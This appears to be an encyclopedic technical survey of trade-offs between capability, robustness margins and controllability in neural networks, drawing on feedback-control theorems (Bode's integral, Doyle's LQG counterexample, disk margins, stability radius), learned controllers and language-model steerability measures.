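# Trade-offs between capability and controllability or robustness margins in neural networks

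## Capability, margin and controllability: what is being compared

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of numbers and passes it through a fixed nonlinear curve. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. A separate question is whether a network that improves at its task also moves closer to failure under disturbance or becomes harder to direct. Control engineers, machine-learning theorists and testers of language models have each worked on some version of this question, but they mean different things by "robust" and "controllable".

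### Function and dynamical system

In the simplest description, a network is a function that maps an input x to an output y. This description is complete for an image classifier, which takes in pixels, outputs a label, and carries nothing over to the next image.

Other uses need a description that includes time. A dynamical system has a state, which changes from step to step, and an input that acts on the state. The plainest case is the recurrent network, an older design for sequences, which Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, write in a form equivalent to

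hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + c)

Here hₜ is the state at step t, xₜ is the new input, W and U are matrices of weights, c is a constant offset, and tanh is a function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. Each step reuses the previous state, so a small error can shrink or grow from step to step. The same can happen when a network controls a machine in a feedback loop, because each command it sends changes the next measurement it receives.

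A language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, also fits this description. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole sequence of tokens so far as the state. At each step, either the user adds a token or the model samples one from its probability distribution. Unlike the systems in engineering textbooks, this one has a state that grows, and the user and model never add to it at the same time. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer step, one turn of a dialogue. The input is the user's prompt, and a "readout map" converts the reply into the quantity of interest, such as its length or a formality score.

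### Capability and margin

Capability is how well a system does its task under the conditions it was designed or trained for. Control theorists call this nominal performance. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability relative to a stated evaluation protocol and prefers the term to "intelligence", which has no agreed definition.

A robustness margin is the size of the smallest disturbance, of a stated kind, that makes the system fail. The kind matters because a disturbance can affect a neural network in at least three places: its input, its weights, and the feedback loop around it. An invented network with two weights shows that the input and weight margins can differ. It computes y = v·w·x and answers "yes" when y exceeds 1. With both weights at 1 and an input of 2, the answer is yes, and it changes if the input falls by 1 or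 if either weight falls by 0.5. If w is instead 10 and v is 0.1, the network computes the same function, so its capability and input margin are unchanged, but a fall of only 0.05 in v changes the answer. The weight margin is now ten times smaller, and no test on inputs could detect this because the function is the same.

The same network could also correct a machine's deviation x from its target. If the machine responds with strength g, each step leaves a deviation of (1 − g)·x, so deviations die out when g is between 0 and 2. If g starts at 1, it can double before deviations stop dying out, but if it starts at 1.6, it can rise only by a factor of 1.25. The network is the same in both cases, so a loop margin depends on both the network and its surroundings.

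For real feedback loops, engineers usually quote a gain margin, the factor by which amplification in the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin, the extra lag the loop tolerates, in degrees. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) describe a loop that survives any rise in gain below 3.6-fold, or any lag below 29.1 degrees. A second loop has comfortable margins, tolerating gain changes by a factor of 0.2 to 2.1 and having a phase margin of 45 degrees, but a small change in gain and phase together makes it unstable. They propose the disk margin, which measures the largest family of combined changes that a loop survives. They also warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined changes. Neural networks are a very rich class of controllers,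 so this warning presumably applies to them.

The margin against weight changes is most cleanly defined for linear systems, in which a matrix A governs how the state evolves. The stability radius is the size of the smallest change to A that makes a stable system unstable. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls a network fragile when that radius is small. A trained language model has no such sharp boundary between working and failing, so the usual substitute is weight sensitivity, the loss of performance caused by a parameter change of a given size.

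A classifier's margin against disturbed inputs is the size of the smallest input change that produces a wrong label. A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. When this constant is small, the function is smooth, so small input changes have small effects on the output. Adversarial training tries to enlarge the margin by training on inputs altered, within a size limit, to cause the most error. For language models, the common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a specified attack makes the model fail.

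Only some of these quantities are margins in the strict sense. A stability radius is one, because it measures the smallest disturbance that causes failure. Weight sensitivity and attack success rate measure the damage from a fixed disturbance, so we can infer little from them about the effect of a slightly stronger disturbance or a cleverer attack.

### Controllability and steerability

Controllability describes whether allowed inputs can bring a system to a chosen state or output, and how much effort that takes. In the standard definition, which Bhargava and colleagues restate, a state is reachable from a starting point if some sequence of inputs leads there, and a system is controllable if every state is reachable from every starting point. For a language model, this would mean that prompts can produce any text from any context, which nobody can check. Bhargava and colleagues therefore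 define a statistical version called k-ε controllability, which a model meets if at most a fraction ε of the target outputs in a dataset are unreachable with prompts of at most k tokens.

Definitions of controllability for language models differ on which starting contexts they cover. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) requires only that, for each meaningful sentence, there is some opening text from which the model reaches it almost surely. This is weaker than requiring the model to reach the sentence from every context, because the user can choose the opening. Cheng and colleagues use "reachability" for what is possible from one starting context, "controllability" for what is possible from all of them, and "calibration" for whether the output tracks the control setting. Without calibration, a model could produce text at every level of formality but overshoot whenever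 a user asks for slightly more.

Steerability is how far a stated intervention shifts a model's behaviour towards a target. The intervention may be a prompt or a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes text). For prompts, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how far they pull a model's profile of scores away from its unsteered baseline. For steering vectors, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They apply the vector at several strengths, record the average gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the wanted and unwanted answers at each strength, and fit a straight line. The slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended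 effect. Later work has adopted this measure, including Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*.

Controllability is about whether, from every starting point, some allowed input would work, while steerability describes what one particular intervention did, usually on average. Neither implies the other. The average effect of a steering vector can be positive even though it pushes some inputs the wrong way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of such inputs separately. Even when a suitable input exists, people may fail to find it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) sampled images from image generators and asked people to recreate each one by prompting the generator that had made it. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory,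 although the generator could produce every target. Nosrati and colleagues conclude in their survey that current interventions on language models provide steering rather than guaranteed control.

### A system that responds to every input

It is tempting to treat a highly controllable system as a safe one. The trouble is that a disturbance often enters by the same route as a command. Consider a system whose state is one number x, which drifts back to zero at rate a and which inputs u push with strength b:

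dx/dt = −a·x + b·u

The controllability Gramian is a matrix that measures how strongly inputs move a linear system's state in each direction. Responsiveness is the average of the Gramian's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. In this one-number system, both equal b²/(2a). Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that the Gramian's inverse gives the least input energy needed to bring the state to a target, while the Gramian itself gives the variance of the state when the input is random noise.

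With a and b both 1, the Gramian is 0.5, moving the state to 1 takes 2 units of energy, and noise of unit strength produces a variance of 0.5. Lowering a to 0.1 makes the system ten times easier to control, because the same move takes only 0.2 units of energy. But it also makes the system ten times noisier, with a variance of 5, and ten times closer to instability, because the stability radius, which here equals a, falls from 1 to 0.1.

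If a stays at 1 and b rises to about 3.16, the Gramian is again 5 and the stability radius is still 1. Strong control is therefore compatible with a large margin against altered weights, at least when the designer is free to amplify the input. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove their general inequality between responsiveness and stability radius for input strengths fixed at 1. No choice of a and b, however, can make the system respond strongly to commands and weakly to noise in the same channel, because the same number sets both responses.

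Hoscilowicz makes the corresponding distinction for language models. Authorized steerability is the ability of builders to reliably get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorized steerability is the ability of attackers to elicit behaviour the builders have ruled out. A sentence in the prompt has the same effect whoever typed it, so a system can protect against attackers only if it treats their input differently from the builders' input. A measure of how strongly the system responds does not capture that difference.

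### Three claims about trade-offs

People who say that capability "trades off" against robustness may have any of three claims in mind.

1. For a fixed system, the most capable design is not the most robust one.
2. Across existing models, the more capable ones have smaller margins.
3. Keeping a margin while capability stays the same costs extra compute, data or parameters.

Claim 1 is about a trade-off frontier, the set of designs in which one property cannot improve unless another gets worse. Claim 2 is a statistical claim about the models people have built. One does not follow from the other, though they are easily confused. Four hypothetical models show why. Two are small networks and two are large, and in each pair one is trained for capability and the other for margin.

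| Invented model | Capability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small, trained for capability | 60 | 3 |
| Small, trained for margin | 55 | 5 |
| Large, trained for capability | 85 | 6 |
| Large, trained for margin | 80 | 8 |

At both sizes, the more capable design has the smaller margin, so claim 1 is true. Across all four models, capability and margin rise together, with a correlation of about 0.7, so claim 2 is false. If the large models had margins of 1 and 2 instead, claim 2 would be true and claim 1 would still hold. The results of a survey of released models therefore cannot refute a theorem about designs or be predicted from it.

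The same table illustrates claim 3. Both large networks have a capability of at least 60 and a margin of at least 5, but neither small network does, so a buyer who needs both has to choose a large network. Where claim 3 is true, how margins change as models grow depends on whether developers use the added resources for margin or for capability alone.

Vafa and colleagues report a real case with the same structure, though it concerns steerability rather than a margin. When they artificially restricted what an image model could produce, people steered it better but its range got worse, which is consistent with claim 1. When they compared two existing products, however, people steered the more sophisticated DALL-E 3 no worse than DALL-E 2.

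### The measures

The claims require different evidence, measured in units that cannot be converted into one another, such as degrees of phase and percentage points of attack success. Comparing the "robustness" of two systems is meaningful only within one row of the table below, and usually only for disturbances of the same size.

| Measure | What is disturbed or applied | What is measured | Unit |
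|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and phase margin | Feedback loop: amplification or lag, one at a time | Largest change before instability | Factor (or decibels); degrees |
| Disk margin | Feedback loop: amplification and lag together | Size of the largest family of changes the loop survives | None (pure number) |
| Stability radius | Matrix of a linear system | Smallest change that causes instability | Same as the matrix entries |
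| Responsiveness | Inputs to a linear system | Average singular value of the Gramian | Squared state per unit of input energy |
| Accuracy on altered inputs | Input, within a size limit | Share of correct answers | Percent |
| Lipschitz constant | Input | Largest change in output per change in input | Ratio |
| Attack success rate | Prompt or other input | Share of attempts that cause failure | Percent |
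| Weight sensitivity | Parameters | Loss of performance for a change of given size | Training-loss units or percentage points |
| k-ε controllability | Prompt of at most k tokens | Share of target outputs out of reach | Fraction |
| Steerability, as a slope | Vector added to activations | Shift in score gap per unit of steering strength | Logits |
| Steerability, as a gap | Two opposed prompts | Difference in how often a behaviour occurs | Percentage points |

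## Performance and stability margin in feedback control

The oldest theorems and most exact definitions for the trade-off between performance and stability margin come from feedback control. A feedback controller measures what a machine (the "plant") is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and sends a correction. A neural network can act as the controller, supply the measurements, or both. The classical results mostly concern linear plants and controllers, but some also apply to any neural network that controls a linear plant.

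### The loop and its sensitivity

A linear plant G turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. A linear controller K does the same. Engineers record both changes as one complex number per frequency, and the product L = K·G describes one trip around the loop. Two functions of L then describe how the loop behaves:

S = 1/(1 + L)  and  T = L/(1 + L)

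The sensitivity S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the output. Feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance where S is 0.1 and triples the disturbance where S is 3. The complementary sensitivity T determines how much sensor noise reaches the output. S and T always add up to 1, so a controller that rejects disturbances almost completely at some frequency must pass on almost all of the sensor noise at that frequency. The lecture notes *Limitations for SISO systems* present this as the fundamental trade-off of feedback.

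The loop reaches the edge of instability when L equals −1 at some frequency, so stability margins measure how far L is from −1. The gain margin measures this distance when only the size of L changes, and the phase margin measures it when L only lags. The shortest distance in any direction, which is one version of the disk margin, is 1/M, where M is the largest size of S at any frequency. The notes show that the gain can rise by a factor of at least M/(M − 1) and that the phase margin is at least 2·arcsin(1/(2M)). For example, if feedback at most doubles a disturbance (M = 2), the gain can at least double and the loop tolerates at least 29 degrees of lag.

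Minimising the peak of S therefore improves both worst-case performance and the stability margin. The two conflict when the designer minimises something else, such as an average.

### Doyle's counterexample

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the long-run average of squared deviations plus squared control effort, assuming a linear plant and Gaussian noise. It combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, with a regulator, which multiplies that estimate by a fixed gain.

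If sensors measure the whole state without noise, the filter is unnecessary, and the regulator alone has guaranteed margins of 60 degrees of phase and 6 decibels of gain (a factor of two). *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) settled an open question by showing that no margins are guaranteed when the filter is in the loop.

The proof is a plant with two states, one command u and one measurement y:

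dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here w is random noise that pushes the plant and v is sensor noise of strength 1. The cost is the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer chooses q, which says how much deviations matter compared with control effort, and σ, the assumed strength of w. Solving for the optimum gives a regulator gain f and a filter gain d:

f = 2 + √(4 + q)  and  d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

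A larger q therefore makes the regulator act more strongly, and a larger σ makes the filter follow its measurements more closely. Both changes raise the gains and are natural choices for someone who wants tighter control.

Now let the true plant respond to commands m times as strongly as the designer assumed, so that m = 1 means a perfect model. Stability requires both of these quantities to be positive:

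1 + (1 − m)·d·f  and  d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f

For f = d = 5, this limits m to the range 0.88 to 1.04, and for f = d = 10, to the range 0.92 to 1.01. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for stability. The full stability test on the loop's fourth-degree characteristic polynomial gives the same upper limits and slightly higher lower limits.

| q and σ | f and d | Stable range of m, whole state measured | Stable range of m, with the filter | S for a constant disturbance |
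|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Above 0.4 | 0.915 to 1.04 | 26 |
| 60 | 10 | Above 0.2 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 101 |

Raising the regulator's gain widens the stability margin if the controller measures the whole state, but narrows it if the controller relies on a filter to estimate the state. With the filter, the tolerated rise in gain, 1/(d·f), shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow.

Both gains exceed 4 whenever q and σ are positive, so the loop never tolerates a rise in gain of more than 6.25%. The plant itself allows a much larger margin. The simple controller u = −(3y + 4·dy/dt) keeps the loop stable for every m above 0.5, with no upper limit. But differentiating a noisy measurement greatly amplifies the noise, which raises the LQG cost, and that cost has no term for stability margin. Smoothing the derivative a little makes the cost finite and still lets the gain rise many times over without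 instability, but minimising average cost alone does not select this more robust design.

A learning algorithm that minimises the same cost should converge to the same controller. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Venkataraman and Seiler in which gradient descent, applied to Doyle's plant, converged to controllers with poor margins. The gradients were exact, so estimation error cannot explain the result.

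Doyle proved that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, but he did not prove that they are usually fragile. An engineer can compute the margins of any given design and change q and σ if they are too small. For learned controllers too, low average cost is no evidence of a margin, so designers have to check the margin separately.

### Bode's integral and the limits a plant imposes

In Doyle's example a better-chosen controller escapes the problem. Other limits hold for every controller. The best known is the sensitivity integral of Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories whose work on feedback dates from the 1930s and 1940s:

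∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π · (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L)

An unstable pole is a rate at which part of the system grows without control. Frequencies at which feedback suppresses disturbances have |S| below 1 and contribute negative area. The total area is fixed, so frequencies at which feedback amplifies disturbances must contribute enough positive area to compensate.

Suppose that L has no unstable poles and that feedback halves all disturbances between 0 and 1 radian per second. This creates a negative area of 0.69, which an equal positive area must offset. If the controller fits the positive area into the next 1 radian per second, it doubles disturbances there. If it can spread the area evenly over 10 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances there by only 7%. An unstable pole at 1 adds 3.14 to the positive area, which raises the amplification over the same 10 radians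 per second to 47%.

The formula applies only when the loop is linear, unchanging in time and stable once closed, has one command and one measurement, and L falls off at high frequency at least as fast as 1/ω². If L falls off more slowly, an extra term can relax the constraint. The trade-off matters in practice because sensors, motors and models are reliable only up to some frequency, and the amplification has to fit below it. Without that limit, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly that it would not matter, because the integral runs to infinite frequency.

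Some plants impose a minimum on the peak of S as well. A plant with a "right-half-plane zero" initially responds in the wrong direction, as the front of a reversing car does when it first swings out to the side opposite the turn. If a plant has one such zero at z and one unstable pole at p, then for every stabilising linear controller

peak of |S| ≥ (z + p)/|z − p|

and the same bound holds for the peak of |T|. *Limitations for SISO systems* works through a plant with p = 1 and z = 4, for which both peaks are at least 1.67. The notes also give rules of thumb for bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which feedback is effective. It must exceed about 2p to catch the instability, must stay below about z/2, and cannot exceed 1 divided by the loop's time delay. A plant that grows at rate p is therefore very hard to control well if the delay is longer than 1/(2p).

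These bounds do not depend on the controller, so adding parameters to it cannot relax them. Xu and colleagues point to comparable bounds for linear plants with nonlinear, time-varying controllers, a class that includes neural networks.

They then tested whether the limits show up in learning. The task was to balance a simulated one-metre pole on a cart using a camera. They hid the top of the pole, so the controller could see only up to a height ℓ₀. Looking lower on the pole moves the plant's zero closer to its unstable pole, which makes balancing harder, just as a broomstick is harder to balance when you look at your hand instead of the tip. With the simulator's masses and step length, the formula they use gives a lower bound on the peak amplification of sensor noise of 2.1 when 90% of the pole is visible, 2.9 at 80% and 3.9 at 70%.

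A convolutional network, trained on 40,000 images for each setting, estimated the position of the visible point. Its typical error was 0.03% of the range with a depth camera and 0.25% with a colour camera. Two kinds of controller used these estimates. One was trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. The other was an H-infinity controller, which minimises the worst-case gain over all frequencies, based on a model fitted to data. As Xu and colleagues hid more of the pole, both kinds performed worse and needed more data, and the effect was greater with the noisier colour camera. Reinforcement learning did not find a way around the limit, but the results match the theory only in direction, because the bound concerns worst-case noise near the upright position and does not predict a learning curve.

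### What robustness costs in nominal performance

Neither Doyle nor Bode says how much performance a designer must give up for a given amount of robustness. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, derive bounds on it for a linear system that evolves in steps:

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ + δₜ

Here w is random noise and δ is a disturbance chosen by an adversary, who knows everything up to the present step and has a limited average power. They define three costs, all built from squared deviations and squared control effort:

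- The nominal cost is the average cost with random noise and no adversary. The LQG controller minimises it.
- The robust cost is the worst the adversary can do when there is no random noise. An H-infinity controller minimises it.
- The adversarial cost is the expected cost when both are present. The idea comes from adversarial training in machine learning.

A controller with a low robust cost also tolerates larger modelling errors. If the worst-case gain from δ to the deviations is g, the loop stays stable under any unmodelled feedback from the deviations to δ with a gain below 1/g.

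In the theorems, the adversary pays a price of γ² per unit of disturbance energy instead of having a fixed budget. A low γ means a strong adversary and hence a cautious controller, and as γ grows the controller approaches the nominal one. The quantity of interest is the extra nominal cost, meaning how much worse the cautious controller does when no adversary turns up. When the controller sees the whole state and γ is large enough, that extra cost lies between two limits, which in simplified form are

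c₁·σ²·η²/γ⁴  and  c₂·σ²/(ν·γ⁴)

σ² is the variance of the random noise, and c₁ and c₂ collect other properties of the system. The remaining symbols come from two different controllability Gramians. ν is the smallest singular value of the Gramian for the control input u, so it is small when some direction of the state is hard to steer. η is the largest singular value of the Gramian for the disturbances, computed with the nominal controller running, so it is large when disturbances can easily push the controlled system somewhere.

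Robustness therefore requires giving up little performance when the controller can steer the state well in every direction, and a lot when disturbances can push it easily in every direction. In the one-number system of the previous section, stronger control also brought stronger noise because both used the same channel. Here disturbances act on the state directly, so a stronger input helps only the controller.

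The size of the effect can be calculated for a system with a single state x, which becomes x + b·u plus noise at each step. The loss weights deviations and effort equally, and γ² is 8. With b = 1, the loss is 1.618 for the nominal controller and 1.629 for the cautious one, an increase of 0.7%. With b = 0.5, the losses are 2.56 and 2.88, an increase of 12.6%. When b is below about 0.38, no controller can meet this level of robustness.

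Lee and colleagues prove similar bounds for estimating a state from measurements, where the relevant property is observability, or how well the measurements reveal the state. Their simulations follow the predicted trends, though in the scalar estimation example the upper bound exceeds the true value by several orders of magnitude. A designer can therefore use the formulas to identify which systems face a more severe trade-off, but not to predict how severe it will be. For a controller that must both estimate and steer, which is Doyle's setting and the usual one in practice, they have no theorem, but in their simulations poor controllability and poor observability compound each other. They also simulated the camera-and-pole task, linearised around the upright position, and found that the trade-off became more severe as the visible point moved down the pole.

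### Relying on a learned sensor

A feedback loop with a linear controller can still include a neural network, for example to process camera images. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study a vehicle that estimates its position from images. A learned perception map turns each image into a measurement y = C·x + v, where x is the vehicle's state and v is the map's error. A linear filter then updates its estimate of x by adding a gain K times the difference between the measurement and the predicted measurement.

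They measure accuracy by the filter's mean squared error when v has the covariance R seen in training, and fragility by the rate at which that error grows as R changes. They call this rate the sensitivity (a different quantity from S above). They prove that, among filters on the trade-off frontier, lower error always comes with higher sensitivity. The frontier runs from the Kalman filter, which is the most accurate and the most sensitive, to a filter with zero gain.

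A filter at the zero-gain end of this range (K = 0) ignores the camera, so camera noise cannot affect it. It is perfectly robust in the theorem's sense but nearly useless.

In a one-dimensional example of this comparison, the state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and the process noise and sensor noise both have variance 1.

| Filter gain K | Error in training conditions | Added error per unit of added noise variance | Beats the Kalman filter once noise variance exceeds |
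|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Kalman) | 0.60 | 0.41 | – |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 12.4 |

The "robust" filters outperform the Kalman filter only if conditions become much worse than in training. If conditions improve, the Kalman filter gains the most, because its performance is highly sensitive to changes in either direction. Simulations by Al Makdah and colleagues show the same pattern. When they raised the noise variance from 0.1 to 2.5, the controller with the robust filter tracked its path better, but for small changes the one with the Kalman filter still did better.

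The theorem applies only under several assumptions. The filter must be linear with a fixed gain, which excludes a filter that detects rain and lowers its gain. Only the spread of the errors changes, whereas a network given unfamiliar images may also be wrong in a consistent direction. The sensitivity is a rate of change for typical noise, as the paper notes, and does not describe one worst-case image. The theorem also assumes Gaussian errors, but the trade-off remains in one simulation that instead uses error distributions from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather. The evidence for the complete loop of filter and controller is also numerical.

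The theorem holds the network fixed, so it does not cover what happens when perception improves, but the one-dimensional case can be extended to do so. If a better network cuts the sensor's noise variance from 1 to 0.1, the best filter relies on the camera more, with a gain of 0.91. Its error falls from 0.60 to 0.09, but its sensitivity doubles, from 0.41 to 0.84. If bad weather then adds the same amount of noise to both systems, the one with the better network remains more accurate until the added variance exceeds about 1.2, nearly twelve times its own training noise. A more capable sensor thus makes the system more dependent on it, but the system is worse off only when the sensor fails badly.

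Dependence on a neural network is less dangerous if the controller avoids situations in which the network fails. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats the network's error as a disturbance that grows as the system moves away from states it visited in training. The paper shows that a robust controller can keep the system close to those states if the network generalises well enough around them. The controller's robustness then helps keep perception accurate, and accurate perception helps the controller stay near those states.

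### Margins of neural controllers

When the controller is a neural network, researchers can test directly whether better-performing networks have smaller stability margins. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, provide data from a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. They computed the most power-efficient flight to a hovering point from 200,000 starting positions and trained 27 networks to imitate those flights. The networks had between one and nine hidden layers, each 50, 100 or 200 units wide.

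Izzo and colleagues found that all 27 networks kept the quadcopter stable near the hovering point. They found no clear relation between a network's architecture and how quickly small deviations died out or how fast they oscillated. A stability margin measures how large a disturbance the loop survives. Recovery speed does not measure this, so the finding is not evidence against a trade-off between capability and margin.

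They also computed a true margin, the longest delay between measurement and action before hovering becomes unstable, and here they did find a difference:

| Hidden layers | Mean imitation error (× 1000) | Longest tolerable delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 to 31.7 | 134 to 140 |
| 2 | 7.3 to 11.3 | 26 to 34 |
| 3 | 6.6 to 7.9 | 22 to 24 |
| 4 to 9 | 5.9 to 7.9 | 24 to 91 |

Going from one hidden layer to two cut the imitation error by about two thirds or more and the tolerable delay by three quarters or more. A plausible reason is that the ideal controller changes its command abruptly at the hovering point, so a network that imitates it closely must react steeply there, and steep reactions tolerate little delay. But among the networks 50 units wide, the tolerable delay rose from 23 milliseconds at three layers to 91 at nine, with no loss of accuracy. Only one network was reported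 per architecture, so some of this variation may be due to chance in training.

Simpler controllers can be less robust to some disturbances. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) compared deep networks with small networks and short formulas that imitate them, on two standard pendulum tasks. They changed the simulator's time step or integration method and searched for starting points from which the controller kept failing. The formulas, the simplest of these controllers, did worst under these changes. Their average scores were close to those of the deep networks, but they had many more persistent failures, and the team confirmed with computer-assisted proofs that such failures exist. The simplest networks had done best against delay.

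Engineers can also demand a margin during training. The method in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) alternates between a reinforcement-learning step, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a step that checks whether the new controller provably has the required disk margin. If it does not, the second step moves the weights to a nearby setting that does. The proof treats each of the network's nonlinear units as an uncertain element whose output stays within known limits, so the check becomes a set of matrix inequalities that a standard solver can solve.

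The method was tested on one simulated system, a flexible rod on a cart. The required margin guaranteed that the system would stay stable under a gain change of 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4) or a phase lag of 20 degrees. The maximum reward was 4,000. Two networks without the required margin scored about 3,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500.

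The guarantee reduced the network's reward by a quarter. At the same guaranteed margin, the network's reward was still 50% higher than the linear controller's, so a richer class of controllers improved the achievable trade-off. Junnarkar and colleagues call the ordering a typical trade-off between performance and robustness, but the lost reward may overstate the loss due to robustness itself. Their test is sufficient but not necessary, so it can reject controllers that do have the margin. They also do not report the unconstrained networks' actual margins. They trained on the flexible rod but certified the margin on a simpler model with a rigid one, so the guarantee applies to the flexible rod only if the effect of its bending falls within the uncertainty that the disk margin covers.

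## Responsiveness and fragility in linear and recurrent networks

A recurrent network has feedback loops among its own units, so it can become unstable even when it controls no machine. The weights in these loops determine both its stability and how strongly it responds to inputs. For linear networks, Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a large stability radius limits average responsiveness. Only part of this result carries over to the recurrent networks used in machine learning, which are nonlinear.

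### The inequality for normal networks

Take a linear network of n nodes. The state of each node changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the states, and some of the nodes, called drivers, also receive an outside input of strength 1:

dx/dt = A·x + B·u

The matrix A contains the weights of the links. It is called normal if A·Aᵀ = Aᵀ·A, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. This holds, for example, when every link has a partner of equal weight in the opposite direction. For a normal network with stability radius r,

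responsiveness ≤ (drivers / all nodes) · 1/(2r)

The proof starts from the trace of the Gramian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its singular values. Suppose that a brief impulse raises driver i to 1 at time zero. The network's later response is e^(At)·bᵢ, where bᵢ is the column of B for that driver. The trace adds up the squared size of these responses over time and over all drivers:

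trace = Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ |e^(At)·bᵢ|² dt

Each eigenvalue of A gives the rate at which one pattern of activity grows or decays. Let s be the slowest decay rate. In a normal network the patterns are at right angles, so they cannot combine into a temporary surge, and every response shrinks at least as fast as e^(−st). Each integral is therefore at most 1/(2s). Summing the integrals over the drivers and dividing by the number of nodes gives the inequality with s in place of r. For a normal matrix, s equals r, because the smallest change that causes instability is to slow the decay of the slowest pattern by s.

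A network with 100 nodes, 20 drivers and a radius of 0.5 has a responsiveness of at most 0.2. Doubling the radius halves this limit, as does adding 100 nodes without inputs.

A network can also lie far below the ceiling. If no driver reaches the slowest pattern, the network's fragility does not make it more responsive. The theorem rules out networks that are both very robust and very responsive, but it does not imply that making a network more fragile will make it easier to move.

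Pasqualetti, Favaretto and colleagues illustrate the effect of size in *Fragility and Controllability Tradeoff in Complex Networks* (2018) with two chains of n nodes, each driven only at one end. In both chains, each node acts on the next with weight 1, and the next acts back on it with weight −1. In the first chain only the driven node loses activity, at rate 0.5, while in the second every node does. The first chain's Gramian is the identity matrix at every length, so moving the state by 1 in any direction takes one unit of energy. But the decay rates of all its patterns add up to 0.5, so the slowest rate and the stability radius are both at most 0.5/n.

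| Chain of 100 nodes, one driver | Responsiveness | Stability radius |
|---|---|---|
| Only the driver loses activity | 1 | At most 0.005 |
| Every node loses activity | 0.01 | 0.5 |

### Non-normal networks

Most networks are not normal. The simplest example has two nodes, of which the second receives the input and drives the first:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + k·x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u

A two-node linear network in which node 2 drives node 1 with strength k has the matrix [[−1, k], [0, −1]]. Both eigenvalues are −1 for every k, so checking decay rates alone would not reveal a problem with a large k. But a unit impulse at node 2 produces the response k·t·e^(−t) at node 1, which rises before it decays. With k = 10, it peaks at 3.7. The trace of the Gramian is 1/2 + k²/4, so raising k from 0 to 10 increases it from 0.5 to 25.5.

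The same link makes the network fragile. If node 1 acts back on node 2 with strength ε, the eigenvalues become −1 ± √(k·ε). At k = 10, a reverse link of 0.1 brings one eigenvalue to zero, and any stronger reverse link makes the network unstable. The stability radius is slightly smaller than 0.1, because a disturbance can alter all four entries of the matrix at once.

| k | Slowest decay rate | Stability radius | Responsiveness | Smallest singular value of the Gramian |
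|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.099 | 12.75 | 0.25 |

A network can thus be fragile for two reasons: some pattern decays slowly, or one-way links amplify signals. The general inequality of Pasqualetti and colleagues covers both:

responsiveness ≤ (drivers / all nodes) · (1 + 4·‖A − Aᵀ‖/(3πr)) · 1/r

The quantity ‖A − Aᵀ‖ measures how asymmetric the links are. For the two-node network with k = 10, the formula gives an upper bound of about 220 on responsiveness, while the true value is 12.75. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe the bound as qualitative.

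Asymmetry also eases the trade-off. A normal network with the same radius of 0.099 and one driver among its two nodes could reach a responsiveness of only 2.5, about a fifth of the asymmetric network's.

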